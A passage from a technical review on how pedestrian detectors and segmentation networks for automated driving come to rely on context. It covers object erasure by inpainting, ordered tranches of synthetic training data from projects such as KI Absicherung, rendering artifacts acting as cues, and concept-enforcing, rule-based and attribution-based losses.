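Newer editors based on latent diffusion, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, slightly alter pixels across the whole frame, not just in the erased area. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that networks learn to pick up these changes very easily. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask removes them there. The fill can also preserve information it was meant to hide. In the retrieval tests of *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, two strong networks recovered 9 to 12 points of performance when the surroundings were blurred instead of blanked out, and lost that gain when the pixels were shuffled.

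To check whether the network was responding to traces of the inpainting, Shetty and colleagues mirrored the mask of a car or sign and inpainted that area instead, leaving the object in place. The segmentation barely changed, whereas erasing the object changed it markedly. They show this only for example images. A driving team should count such changes over the whole test set, using the retrained network because it has had a chance to learn the traces. The control resembles the paste-back test but leaves the objects untouched.

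The training set should also include mirrored or randomly placed holes, which serve the same purpose as distractors in copy-paste. The cars in those frames have to stay visible and labelled. Plumb and colleagues add that accuracy should be measured only on unedited images, so that a network can't raise its score by recognising edits.

A small test on street scenes suggests that the type of edit matters. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), a detector prompted to find any "object on the street" marked 175 of 179 white ovals but almost none of the places where inpainting had removed an object. The detector had not been trained on erased images, so the result shows how visible inpainted areas are to an ordinary network but doesn't show what a network would learn from training on them.

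### Driving data and newer editors

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a driving detector or segmentation network on recordings with co-occurring road users erased. The nearest case is *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection* (2025), which painted the recording car's own bonnet out of frames from CULane, a lane-marking dataset. In that study, LaMa, an older inpainting network, was more stable than a diffusion editor. However, the bonnet occupies the same area in every frame, so it is much easier to erase than a row of parked cars.

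So far, researchers have used diffusion editors mainly to test driving models. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erased objects one at a time from 210 nuScenes frames to make 3,062 image pairs, then measured how far a model's planned path moved. Only 5.7 per cent of the objects kept the same rank of influence when the team repeated the test with three random seeds, so a single run is a poor guide to which objects to erase. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared three removal methods on a sample of 100 edited driving frames and chose ObjectClear.

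Outside driving, *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) avoids leaving holes in images by generating new ones, for example of a handbag without a person. It discards any generated image in which a segmentation network doesn't find the expected classes.

The editing model can also learn a context shortcut. *SceneCrafter* (2025), a system for editing driving scenes, reports that a diffusion model trained on busy streets doesn't reliably leave the erased area empty. If it replaces an erased pedestrian with another pedestrian, the new figure has no label, just like an unlabelled person in a replacement background. SceneCrafter therefore trains its editor only on background pixels, so that it learns what empty streets look like. It also edits the images from all the car's cameras together, because an object erased from one view may still be visible in the next.

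Even a good image editor can't erase every object cleanly. To get clean removals from COCO images, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) erased only objects that filled 1.5 to 20 per cent of the image and barely overlapped others, in images with at most ten labelled objects. In a driving frame of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, with the camera from the traffic-cone example, a car seen from behind is large enough only within about 9 metres. Most images of busy streets would also exceed the limit of ten objects. A driving team would have to relax these filters and inspect the results, especially for parked cars that partly hide one another.

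## How synthetic data are ordered in tranches to break correlations

Pasting, background replacement and erasing start from recorded images, so they can only rearrange what a camera has already captured. Rendering software builds the whole scene, which lets a team put any figure on any road in any light without endangering anyone. It also produces exact labels, because it records which object each pixel belongs to. Nobody can list in advance every case in which a detector will fail, so teams order synthetic images in tranches and use the results from one tranche to specify the next.

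### KI Absicherung

The German research project KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI") worked this way. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022), it ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with a budget of 41 million euros, including 19.2 million from the federal economics ministry. Volkswagen led its 24 partners, which included Audi, BMW, Opel, Bosch, Continental, Valeo, Intel and several research institutes. They wanted an evidence-based method for arguing that a neural network in a vehicle is safe enough, and they developed it on one function, detecting pedestrians at urban junctions in images from a single camera.

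Gimm and Schicktanz (2022), in *KI Absicherung*, the final report of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describe how the project ordered its images. One group set out what the detection algorithms needed. Another wrote an ontology, a structured list of what a scene can contain (road users, weather, objects, lighting) and how each item can vary. A work package called "Corner Cases" collected all the requests for data, merged and ranked them, and passed the list to the people who rendered the images. It also looked for corner cases itself, meaning situations where the detector gives an inadequate result when a correct one was expected. The DLR's part was to search recorded paths of road users for critical situations and rebuild the most critical one synthetically. Valeo supplied a digital map of a junction between two named streets as a common setting (Nagel, 2022, *KI-Absicherung*).

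The images became the Synthetic Pedestrian Dataset, or SynPeDS. The paper that introduces it, *SynPeDS* (2022), describes scenarios designed to cover conditions that are relevant to safety or that reduce performance, and does not claim that the dataset is complete or free of bias. Hagn's doctoral thesis, *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (2024), written at Intel, compares six successive tranches. Each added features to the ones before. The tranches were produced with a game engine and a slower renderer that simulates how light travels.

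KI Absicherung was the first of four related projects. The DLR helped pass one of the project's synthetic datasets to a sister project, KI Data Tooling, which used it until it had its own images. dSPACE, a partner in KI Data Tooling, says that project aims to provide methods and tools for generating synthetic data for training and validation.

### The loop

Reduced to its essentials, the procedure is as follows. The team

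1. lists the factors of a scene and the values each may take;
2. draws every factor independently of the others, and of whether a pedestrian is present, then renders the images;
3. trains the detector on them;
4. tests it on freshly rendered images and sorts the errors by factor;
5. renders the failed scenes again with one factor changed at a time, to find the cause;
6. orders the next tranche for the combinations that failed.

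The second step breaks the correlations, for the same reason that drawing backgrounds at random does.

In an invented example, a pedestrian can be in four positions (left of the carriageway, in the oncoming lane, in the car's own lane, right of the carriageway), wear five kinds of clothing, and appear in six surroundings, from a shopping street to a motorway. That makes 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 combinations. If all combinations are equally likely, a tranche of 12,000 pedestrians contains about 100 of each, and so about 500 people in the car's own lane on a motorway, which is more than a team might record in years of driving.

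Even with all 120 combinations present, clothing and surroundings are independent only if the mix of clothing is the same in all six surroundings. Suppose the designers think of motorway pedestrians as road workers and put 1,900 of the 2,000 in high-visibility vests. The detector can then learn to look for a vest, and may miss a driver in a dark coat who has got out of a broken-down car.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Adding five more factors with four values each, such as pose, distance, weather, time of day and degree of occlusion, multiplies the 120 combinations by 1,024, giving 122,880. The 12,000 pedestrians could then cover at most a tenth of them. Any pair of values from two of the four-valued factors would still occur about 750 times, so a team can check every pair, but it may miss a failure that needs three particular values at once.

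The last step can undo the second. Suppose the detector misses many people in dark coats in tunnels, and the first tranche had 2,000 tunnel images with a person and 2,000 without. If the team orders 2,000 more, all showing a person in a dark coat, tunnel images with a person will outnumber those without by 2 to 1, which makes a tunnel evidence of a person, and most people in tunnels will wear dark coats. The order should include as many empty tunnels as tunnels with people, and some of the people should wear other clothing. The team should also complete the fifth step before ordering, because if the detector easily finds the same people in light coats, the cause is probably poor contrast and has little to do with tunnels.

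Intel's generator, VALERIE, automates much of this. Grau and Hagn (2023) developed it under KI Absicherung and published a dataset made with it, VALERIE22, which records details such as the exact share of each pedestrian that is hidden. As Hagn describes it, the program lays out a street with pavements and buildings, places people on it with a set probability of standing in the road, and picks a time of day. When the detector misses someone, the program can rebuild the scene in different light and test again. This gives a paired test without the edges left by cutting and pasting, and a team can repeat it for any factor the generator controls.

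### A tranche that taught a new shortcut

Tranche 3 of SynPeDS shows the effect of keeping one factor, pedestrian placement, fixed. Hagn plotted its pedestrians by distance and viewing angle, and most fell on two sharp parallel lines because the renderers had placed people on the pavements and nobody on the road.

He then rendered a pedestrian standing in the road behind each of three objects and tested a DeepLabv3+ segmentation network trained on tranche 3 on the images. The network recognised the person every time and labelled the road correctly almost everywhere, but it marked the patch beneath the person as pavement. In its training images, people had always stood on pavements. Franchi and colleagues suspected the same association in a network trained on real Cityscapes images. In a car this error could be serious, because the route-planning software might take a person in the road for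 one on the pavement.

The evidence is three versions of a single scene, and Hagn does not count how often the error occurs. In the same images, the segmentation network and a detector trained on tranche 3 also failed to cover the person's spread arms, probably because no figure in that tranche held such a pose. Changing the object in front of the person made little difference to the segmentation, which suggests that the network relied less on that object than on the link between people and pavement.

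When Hagn trained on successive tranches together and tested on Cityscapes, adding tranche 4 reduced accuracy. He attributes this to a bias in where that tranche placed its pedestrians, but the plot he refers to shows tranche 3, so this explanation is loosely supported. Still, the result shows that ordering more data can make a network worse.

### Rare cases, accuracy and context reliance

Teams that say a tranche "worked" may mean that the images covered rare cases, that accuracy rose, or that the detector relied less on context. Counting cases shows coverage, and scoring the detector on real images shows accuracy. Showing that the detector relies less on context requires a paired test before and after training, which the studies below omit.

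Researchers were rendering dangerous situations for training before KI Absicherung. For *Expecting the Unexpected*, Huang and Ramanan (2017) searched the web for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and collected 951 photographs of people in precarious situations, including children running in the road and people tripping. They used half for training and half for testing. They made the rendered images in a game engine, using 20 animated figures, including cyclists and a skateboarder, and 1,726 background photographs. The software randomly chose the number of figures (four to eight), their positions, angles and movements, the background and the light within set ranges, and rejected scenes in which figures overlapped by more than 20 per cent.

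Most of the rendered images looked unlike the real photographs, so Huang and Ramanan trained a second network to tell rendered images from real ones. They ran it on 8,000 new rendered images and kept the ones it scored as most likely to be real, which they called imposters. Performance was best with roughly equal numbers of imposters and real training images, about 500 of each. The table gives the share of pedestrians missed in the real test photographs, at one false detection per ten images.

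| Training images | Missed at IoU 0.5 | Missed at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered only | 83.5% | 95.2% |
| Real precarious scenes only | 72.4% | 93.7% |
| Rendered, then real | 48.5% | 77.1% |
| Rendered, then real and imposters mixed | 46.0% | 74.9% |
| Rendered, then the mix, then real again | 42.5% | 73.7% |

Coverage and accuracy on rare scenes both improved. At the looser threshold, pre-training on rendered images accounts for 24 of the 30 points gained over real images alone, and the imposters and the final round of real images together account for the other 6. The baseline is weak, though, because it was trained on fewer than 500 photographs. The same network trained only on ordinary Caltech street images missed 58.8 per cent, which was better than the one trained on precarious scenes alone. Huang and Ramanan did not try training on Caltech images first and precarious ones second,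 so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the unusual positions and how much from having more pictures of people. They describe the final model's performance on Caltech as lacklustre and suggest that differences in the size and shape of the pedestrians are the reason.

They did not test context reliance, and their selection step may have made it harder to reduce. The software sampled position and background independently, but the second network then chose the images that most resembled the web photographs. If certain people tend to appear in certain places in those photographs, the same may be true of the chosen images.

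In his work on VALERIE, Hagn measures coverage more directly. For each pedestrian, he recorded ten factors that affect how hard the pedestrian is to detect: four for the position and size of the bounding box, the distance, the number of visible pixels, the share of the pedestrian that is hidden, and three measures of contrast with the background. He compressed these into two numbers, plotted each pedestrian as a point on a plane, and drew a boundary around the rendered pedestrians. Real pedestrians from CityPersons that fell outside the boundary were cases the rendered data lacked. A parameter, α, sets how closely the boundary follows the points, and Hagn considers values from 0.7 to 1.0 reasonable.

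| Rendered sequences in use | Real pedestrians outside, α = 0.7 | Real pedestrians outside, α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0057 | 70 | 40 |
| 0057 and 0058 | 38 | 28 |
| 0057 to 0060 | 35 | 19 |

The team used these gaps to decide what each new sequence should contain. Some fall was to be expected, since adding almost any varied images widens the boundary. The ten factors also leave out the surface a person stands on, so a sequence could close every gap in the table without showing a pedestrian on a carriageway.

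Accuracy also rose. A segmentation network trained on all the VALERIE images came within 1 per cent of one trained on real Cityscapes images at finding people in Cityscapes. Across all classes, however, no rendered set came close to the real-data network's mean IoU of 82.3 per cent. The number of different human figures mattered more than the number of images. VALERIE did better than SynPeDS with far fewer frames, and Hagn concludes that adding frames with the same figures does not improve a network's performance on real images.

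Hagn's last measure compares where people appear in the rendered images with where they appear in Cityscapes. The two VALERIE sequences with the most similar placement also gave the best results on Cityscapes. The pattern was weaker in SynPeDS, where tranche 5 did better than tranche 4 despite less similar placement. Hagn attributes this to tranche 5's larger set of human figures.

A team that orders tranches to resemble Cityscapes copies that dataset's correlations into the rendered data, so accuracy and independence from context conflict here, as they do with context-guided pasting. A tranche can serve either aim, and the team has to decide which one before it looks at the score.

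### Finding what a real detector lacks

Rendered images can also show what is missing from real training data. A detector may miss a person because the figure is small, dark or hidden, and more training images may not fix that. It may also miss a person because its training data included no one similar. To separate these causes, Hagn trained a small classifier on the ten factors to predict whether a rendered pedestrian was detectable. The classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.93 on held-out data. If it predicted that a pedestrian was detectable but the detector under test missed them, Hagn counted the miss as a gap in the detector's training data.

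A detector trained on CityPersons had 23 such gaps, and one trained on the larger EuroCity Persons dataset had 15. Both missed a man in traditional Arabian clothing and had trouble with people who were sitting or kneeling, most of all with a sitting child. The next tranche can be ordered to fill these gaps in clothing, posture and age. The results don't show how context affects detection, because Hagn did not vary the surroundings of each figure.

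With Oliver Grau, his supervisor at Intel, he used the same factors to change the training itself. They ran a detector on rendered images and collected the factors of every pedestrian it missed. Then they gave each real pedestrian in CityPersons a weight according to how closely it resembled the missed ones:

weight = 1 / (1 + d),

where d is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of a group, allowing for the group's spread in each direction. The weight multiplies the pedestrian's share of the loss. A pedestrian exactly at the average of the missed ones has weight 1, and one at distance 3 has weight 0.25. Locations without a pedestrian have a fixed weight, usually 0.5.

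Hagn reports that this improved on the best previous result on the CityPersons benchmark, mainly by reducing false detections and only slightly by finding more pedestrians. Much of the effect may come from the larger relative weight that the formula gives to background. With ten factors, a typical member of the missed group lies at a distance of about 3 from the group's average, so even hard pedestrians usually get a weight of around 0.25, half that of the background.

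The published tests of the method measure only accuracy. The method adds no images, so every pedestrian keeps its usual surroundings. It might even increase reliance on context, because it favours pedestrians that are small, hidden or low in contrast, and the surroundings reduce the loss most for these. The published results don't rule this out, and a paired test on small pedestrians would settle it.

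### The look of rendering as a cue

Rendered images differ from photographs in ways a network can detect. Their edges are too sharp, their surfaces are too clean, and they lack the noise of a real camera sensor. In Huang and Ramanan's experiment, only about 2.5 per cent of the rendered images could reasonably pass for photographs to the network that judged them.

This matters most when nearly all the unusual cases are rendered. In the invented copy-paste example, only 100 of 10,000 real pedestrians are on the carriageway, compared with half of the locations without people, so a carriageway location counts 50 to 1 against a person being there. The team now adds 5,000 rendered pedestrians, all on the carriageway, and rendered locations without people, half of them on the carriageway. Over the whole set, the share of pedestrians on the carriageway rises to 34 per cent and the ratio falls to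 about 1.5 to 1, which looks like success.

Now 98 per cent of the pedestrians on the carriageway are rendered. A network that can recognise rendering can keep treating the carriageway as strong evidence against a person in photographs, where this is still true, and treat it as evidence for a person in rendered images. That gives a lower loss than one compromise rule for both. The detector would then pass every test on rendered images, including a paired test, and still miss a real person on a motorway. The cut edge of a pasted pedestrian carries a similar risk, but rendering affects the look of the whole frame, which gives the network more to learn from.

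Rendering ordinary street scenes as well stops a network from treating the synthetic look as a sign of a person in the road, but it leaves the old rule for photographs intact, so the team also has to make rendered images and photographs harder to tell apart. Hagn and Grau added blur, colour fringes, sensor noise and exposure control to SynPeDS images. To choose the settings, they trained one network on the altered images and another on real Cityscapes images, scored both on each Cityscapes test image, and adjusted the settings until the two sets of scores were as alike as possible. This raised the mean IoU on Cityscapes by around 7 per cent. The content of the scenes had not changed, so networks evidently respond to camera effects.

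A simpler test in Hagn's thesis supports the same conclusion. Hagn added increasing amounts of noise to the test images for three networks. Small amounts helped the networks trained on Cityscapes and VALERIE, whose images contain similar noise, but hurt the one trained on A2D2, a real driving dataset recorded by Audi. Imitating a camera more closely therefore narrows the difference between synthetic and real images, but neither experiment shows that it stops a network from keeping separate rules for the two.

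AI Sweden's *SMIRK Dataset* includes non-human objects as another safeguard. SMIRK is a demonstrator of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, and its simulated images show either one of eight pedestrian models or one of five plain grey shapes crossing a country road. Because the shapes are also rendered and cross the same road, a detector can't identify a person just from the look of the image or the presence of an object in the lane. It could still tell pedestrians from shapes by colour or texture, so shapes in human clothing would make a stricter test. All the images show one straight road in open country, in clear weather and without other traffic. This suits a system designed for such roads, but a detector can't learn from these images to cope with a change of surroundings.

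Real images of unusual cases are the most direct protection, even in small numbers, because they contradict the old rule where it applies. If 1,000 of the real pedestrians in the example stood on the carriageway instead of 100, the evidence against a person there would fall from 50:1 to 5:1 in photographs, whatever the rendered images contained. Video from generative models carries the same risk. However realistic it looks, a network may learn traces of the generation process if the people in the road appear in generated clips and everyone else appears in recordings. Before spending on another tranche, a team should run its paired test on photographs, with real pedestrians moved to unusual places, and compare the result with the same test on rendered scenes. If reliance on context has fallen only in the rendered scenes, more of them are unlikely to help.

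## Losses that enforce human concepts

The remedies so far all change the training images. A concept-enforcing loss instead changes the training objective. The idea is that a detector that recognises heads, arms and legs will rely less on the pavement to detect people.

In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020), who worked at the car-parts supplier Continental, proposed a template for arguing that a neural network is safe. They considered the methods recommended by ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, poor at finding systematic faults in neural networks. One branch of their template must show that the network uses the concepts essential to its task, with evidence from concept analysis and concept enforcement.

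### A concept as a direction

A layer of a network describes each position in the image by a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, which one can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A concept embedding is a direction in this space that separates positions showing the concept from positions that don't. To find the embedding for "head", a team marks the heads in some images, runs the images through the trained network and fits a linear classifier to the layer's output. The classifier's score for concept c at position p is

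s_c(p) = σ(w_c · f(p) + b_c),

where f(p) is the layer's output at that position, w_c the concept embedding, b_c a constant that sets the threshold, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a layer had only two numbers per position, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. An output of (2, 1) would then score 0.88 for "head", and an output of (0, 1) would score 0.12.

The classifier has to be this simple because a powerful one could learn to find heads by itself, even in the raw image, and its success would reveal little about the network.

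### The workflow and the loss

Schwalbe and Schels propose five steps. The team

1. picks the concepts that matter for the task, for example from the list of scene elements behind a synthetic data generator;
2. turns them into a formal vocabulary, including relations such as "belongs to";
3. writes rules in that vocabulary, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian" or "pedestrians usually don't fly";
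4. checks with an automatic solver whether the network obeys the rules;
5. if it doesn't, retrains it with counterexamples or a modified loss.

One of their example rules is that a detector should work equally well whatever the colour of a pedestrian's clothes. A similar rule for the surface under the pedestrian's feet would target context reliance directly. But to enforce it, the team would need images of pedestrians on other surfaces, which would again require pasting or background replacement.

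Schwalbe and Schels don't write out the modified loss. Its usual form is

L = L_task + λ · L_concept,

where L_task is the detector's ordinary loss and λ sets how much the concepts count. For each concept, L_concept is the average over positions of

−[y_c(p) · ln s_c(p) + (1 − y_c(p)) · ln(1 − s_c(p))],

with y_c(p) equal to 1 where an annotator marked the concept and 0 elsewhere. If the score for "head" is 0.3 at a position that shows a head, the term there is 1.20, and it falls to 0.11 when the score reaches 0.9.

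The same formula can be used to analyze a network or to enforce a concept in it. Analysis trains only w_c and b_c and leaves the network unchanged, while enforcement also trains the network so that f(p) becomes easier to separate into "head" and "no head".

### The digit 3 in a traffic-sign classifier

Schwalbe and Schels tested only the analysis. They trained a small classifier to 98.2 per cent accuracy on 15 classes of German traffic signs, then looked for speed-limit digits in its third convolutional block. The concept classifier needed a window of 3 by 4 positions because the lower halves of "3" and "5" look the same.

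The team measured success by set IoU, the total overlap between predicted and true digit areas across the test set, divided by the total area of their union. The best result for "3", a mean of 0.473 over ten runs, came from a cross-entropy loss after the team had pre-trained the concept vector on equal numbers of windows with and without the digit. Without pre-training, the same loss reached only 0.094, so a low score can mean that the search failed rather than that the network lacks the concept.

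The test was also easy. Only one speed limit in the dataset, 30, contains a 3, so the concept coincides with a class that the network had already learned to recognise. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, has no classes for heads and legs.

Schwalbe and Schels suggest that enforcing human concepts would not lower accuracy, and could even be done by fine-tuning after ordinary training. They base this on other researchers' results, in which logical rules about classes or extra sub-tasks improved networks. They did not train a network this way themselves, and they left pedestrian detection for later work.

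### Body parts as a second training target

*V2F-Net* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is the closest thing to concept enforcement in a pedestrian detector. It is designed for people partly hidden by others, and it first detects the visible region of a pedestrian, then estimates the box around the whole body. During training, an extra module divides the body into five parts and predicts which are visible. For each part, the module multiplies a stored vector with the network's representation of the pedestrian and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, which is the formula for a concept score without the constant. The total loss is the detection loss plus weighted losses for the full-body box and the parts. The module is needed only during training, so it adds no computing time in the car.

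The table shows the contributions of the two-step design and the part loss separately. The miss rate is averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, and lower is better. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | CrowdHuman, AP | CrowdHuman, miss rate | CityPersons, AP | CityPersons, miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85.18 | 46.95 | 95.25 | 12.32 |
| Two-step detection | 90.81 | 43.06 | 95.89 | 11.33 |
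| Two-step detection with part loss | 91.03 | 42.28 | 96.19 | 10.08 |

The part loss accounts for 0.78 points of the 4.67-point drop in miss rate on CrowdHuman, a set of crowd photographs, and 1.25 points of the 2.24-point drop on the street scenes of CityPersons. Xiang and colleagues do not report the variation across repeated runs, and the CityPersons validation set has only 500 images, so the size of the gain on CityPersons is uncertain.

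They did not measure reliance on background, and their part labels don't rule it out. The five parts are fixed sections of the full-body box, not legs or other body parts marked by annotators, and a part counts as visible if the box around the visible region covers at least half of it. A network could therefore predict the labels correctly from context, for example by learning that the lower sections are hidden whenever a car bonnet appears beneath a torso.

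### Rules as losses

A team can also turn a rule into a loss by replacing true and false with scores between 0 and 1. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022), written as part of KI Absicherung, compares several ways of doing this. In one, the score for "if A, then B" is 1 − a + a · b, where a and b are the network's scores for A and B.

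A loss can penalise a network for breaking the rule that a head belongs to a person. If the network scores a position 0.9 for "head" and 0.2 for "person", the rule holds to degree 0.28, and the loss is one minus that degree, or 0.72. Raising the person score to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.09. But lowering the head score to 0.1 cuts it to 0.08, so the network can satisfy the rule about as well by no longer recognising the head. Preventing this requires a separate loss with labelled heads. Schwalbe and colleagues used their rules only to check trained detectors, and suggested fine-tuning with them as a next step.

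Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, trained with rules on real driving videos. Their dataset has 22 videos of about eight minutes each. Every box is labelled with the road user, its action and its location, using 41 labels in all. Most of the 243 rules they wrote forbid a pair of labels, such as a traffic light being both red and green. Others link actions to road users, such as the rule that anything crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses the same dataset and gives more examples, such as the rule that a traffic light cannot turn left.

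Six networks trained in the ordinary way broke at least one rule in more than 90 per cent of their predictions. The share rose to 99 per cent when the team counted only labels with a score above 0.9. Some of these violations are probably boxes with no label above the threshold, because the rules require each box to be labelled as a road user or traffic light.

The best model combined a loss built from the rules with a final step that corrects any prediction that still breaks one. It raised mean AP from 30.78 to 31.81 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 15.98 to 17.27 at 0.75. These gains come from the loss and the correction combined. Neither AP nor the count of broken rules measures reliance on background. The rules apply only to the labels of boxes that the network has already produced, so missing a pedestrian breaks none of them.

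The team kept only rules that every label in the dataset obeyed. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people don't always do so. A loss built on that rule would have added a context shortcut to the training objective by penalising the network for reporting someone who crosses elsewhere.

### Losses on the explanation

A third family of losses works on an attribution map, which measures how much each position in the image contributed to the network's score. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained image classifiers on PASCAL VOC and COCO to keep these contributions inside the box around the object. In one of their examples, a person in the picture had raised a classifier's score for "bicycle".

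They compared four versions of the extra loss. One wants the contributions spread evenly over the box, corners of background included. Another rewards high contributions inside the box but does nothing about those outside, and a third does the reverse. Their own proposal, the Energy loss, is the negative of

(positive contributions inside the box) / (all positive contributions).

If 30 of the 50 units of positive contribution fall inside the bicycle's box, the ratio is 0.6 and the loss is −0.6. Moving evidence from the person to the bicycle lowers the loss, whichever parts of the box the network uses. Rao and colleagues report that the method still works when only 1 per cent of the training images have boxes.

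Of these related works, only theirs tested a change of background. They used Waterbirds-100, a version of the bird dataset in which every training image shows landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, while the test images show both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. They report that guidance with a small number of boxes improved accuracy on these mixed test images. Like the other Waterbirds results, this one comes from a setting quite different from street scenes.

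A high ratio is weaker evidence than that test, because the loss optimises the ratio directly. Deep layers also mix an object with its surroundings, so a contribution located on the pedestrian may still depend on the pavement. Applying the loss to the input pixels avoids most of this problem. Rao and colleagues also note that many attribution methods describe inaccurately how a network works. Training a network to produce a good map from an inaccurate method may change the map more than it changes the network's use of the surroundings.

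Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use attribution in the opposite way. Their method finds the regions whose removal would push the classifier towards a competing class, covers them with blurred or averaged pixels, and trains on the altered image with the original label, so that the network has to find other evidence. The method raised the accuracy of a classifier based on CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, by 5.70 per cent on ImageNet and by 18.04 per cent on a test set of drawings and other renditions.

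Those tests don't isolate the background, and covering parts of the image could either reduce or increase reliance on context. If the classifier had relied on the pavement, covering it would force the classifier to rely on the person. If it had relied on the head and torso, covering them would train it to predict "pedestrian" from what remains, which in a street scene may be mostly pavement. Chen and colleagues require the covered image to keep enough of the original object, but a driving team should also check what each mask hides.

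### From representing a head to relying on it

Suppose a team adds a concept loss for heads and legs, and the retrained detector marks them correctly on new images. To conclude that it now relies less on the pavement, the team needs four premises:

1. The layer contains information about heads and legs.
2. The head and leg scores respond to heads and legs, and not to what usually surrounds them.
3. The detection score depends on the head and leg scores.
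4. The pavement has no other route to the detection score.

If a concept can be marked correctly on new images from a layer's output, the layer contains information about that concept. The concept loss trains the layer to contain this information, but ordinary detectors already contain a good deal of it. In Mask R-CNN, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid located eyes with a set IoU of 0.44, legs and arms with 0.33, and wrists with 0.18.

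It is less certain that the scores respond only to the body. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, computed embeddings for more than 50 concepts in seven networks and pasted the objects onto ten kinds of background. Road scenes often made the concepts harder to find. With one of their two methods, IoU on roads was 6.8 per cent lower for cars and 9.7 per cent lower for street signs than on randomly drawn backgrounds. For "person", the effect of roads was small, with IoU 2.3 per cent lower with one method and 1.9 per cent higher with the other, but IoU was 6.9 to 10.7 per cent lower against machinery. These concepts were whole objects, mostly from everyday photographs, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be for a head on a motorway. They show, however, that an embedding can depend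 on the background of its example images. Training the embeddings on randomised backgrounds improved their performance on new backgrounds and reduced it little or not at all on the original ones.

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid found direct evidence that a detector can represent a body part without using it to detect the person. They attached concept classifiers to two detectors trained on COCO and raised an alarm wherever the classifiers found a body part but the detector reported no person. For EfficientDet, the smaller detector, the strictest alarms were right at least 95 per cent of the time and caught about a tenth of the faulty images. Some of these failures were boxes that were too small, rather than people missed altogether. Across all thresholds, the alarm identified faulty images only moderately well, with an area under the curve of 0.70 for EfficientDet and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN, where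 guessing gives 0.5. Neither detector had trained with a concept loss, which might strengthen the link between part and person.

The concept loss does not stop the model from using the pavement, because the detection loss is unchanged and the pavement still lowers it. The concept loss can strengthen the evidence from the body, which leaves the pavement less to contribute. For the distant pedestrian in the earlier invented example, using the pavement cut the loss by 0.36. If better part features raised the body's odds from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1, using the pavement would cut the loss by only 0.11. The incentive to learn the pavement would shrink by about 70 per cent but would not disappear.

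Stronger body features could even let the detector recognise the person on the motorway while the lane counts as much as before. If the body features favoured a person by 200 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, the detector's confidence in that example would rise from 17 to 67 per cent. This is the best argument for the method, but the odds are invented, and only a paired test on detectors trained with and without the concept loss could confirm it.

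Schwalbe and Schels also propose measuring the derivative of the network's output along the concept embedding. This would show that a stronger head signal raises the detection score, but not that the pavement has stopped raising it.

### Leakage and fixed concepts

When one network learns the concepts and the task together, the concept scores can carry information unrelated to the concept. Researchers call this concept leakage, and Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues warn that tying a network's units to concepts during training takes special care to avoid it.

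Leakage can go unnoticed, as in a hypothetical detector that scores heads at 0.95 when the person is on a pavement and at 0.85 when the person is on the carriageway. Both scores count as "head present", so the concept looks perfect in any test of heads. But a later layer can tell the two surfaces apart by checking whether the score is above 0.9. The concept loss is only 0.05 for the first score and 0.16 for the second. If knowing the surface reduces the detection loss by more than that, training will favour scoring heads this way.

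A fixed-concept bottleneck can limit background shortcuts in concept-based networks. The team first trains classifiers for parts such as the head on their own labelled images and freezes them. It then trains the detector's decision on only their outputs, rounded to yes or no if possible. Because the classifiers are frozen, the detection loss cannot make the head score depend on the pavement. The decision has no other input, so the pavement can affect the detection score only through the part scores.

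The frozen classifiers may not respond only to the body. If all the heads in their training images were above pavements, freezing the classifiers preserves whatever they learned from the pavement. The team would have to train them on randomised backgrounds first. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues found that this takes little extra compute, since one new background per image worked about as well as many. Rounding removes fine differences between scores, but a "shoe" classifier that often fires on kerbs would still pass on information about whether a kerb is present.

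A bottleneck also discards everything that its list of concepts doesn't cover. An ordinary concept loss adds a task and still lets the detector use other features of the body, such as gait or clothing. A bottleneck guarantees that the evidence comes from the listed concepts, but losing the other features hurts detection, mainly of people whose body parts are hard to see.

### Labels, distance and bodies that don't fit the list

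Part labels take more effort to annotate than boxes, and most of the work above tries to reduce that effort. Xiang and colleagues computed their five parts from boxes. For COCO, *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) derived masks for limbs and eyes from the points that annotators had placed on joints and faces. Rendering software can record part labels without extra annotation, but a loss that applies only to rendered images may lead the network to treat real and rendered images differently. Rules take even less effort. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe the effort of writing 243 of them as negligible compared with annotating the videos, although they had to drop a sensible one, that nothing can move towards and away at once, because some labels were wrong.

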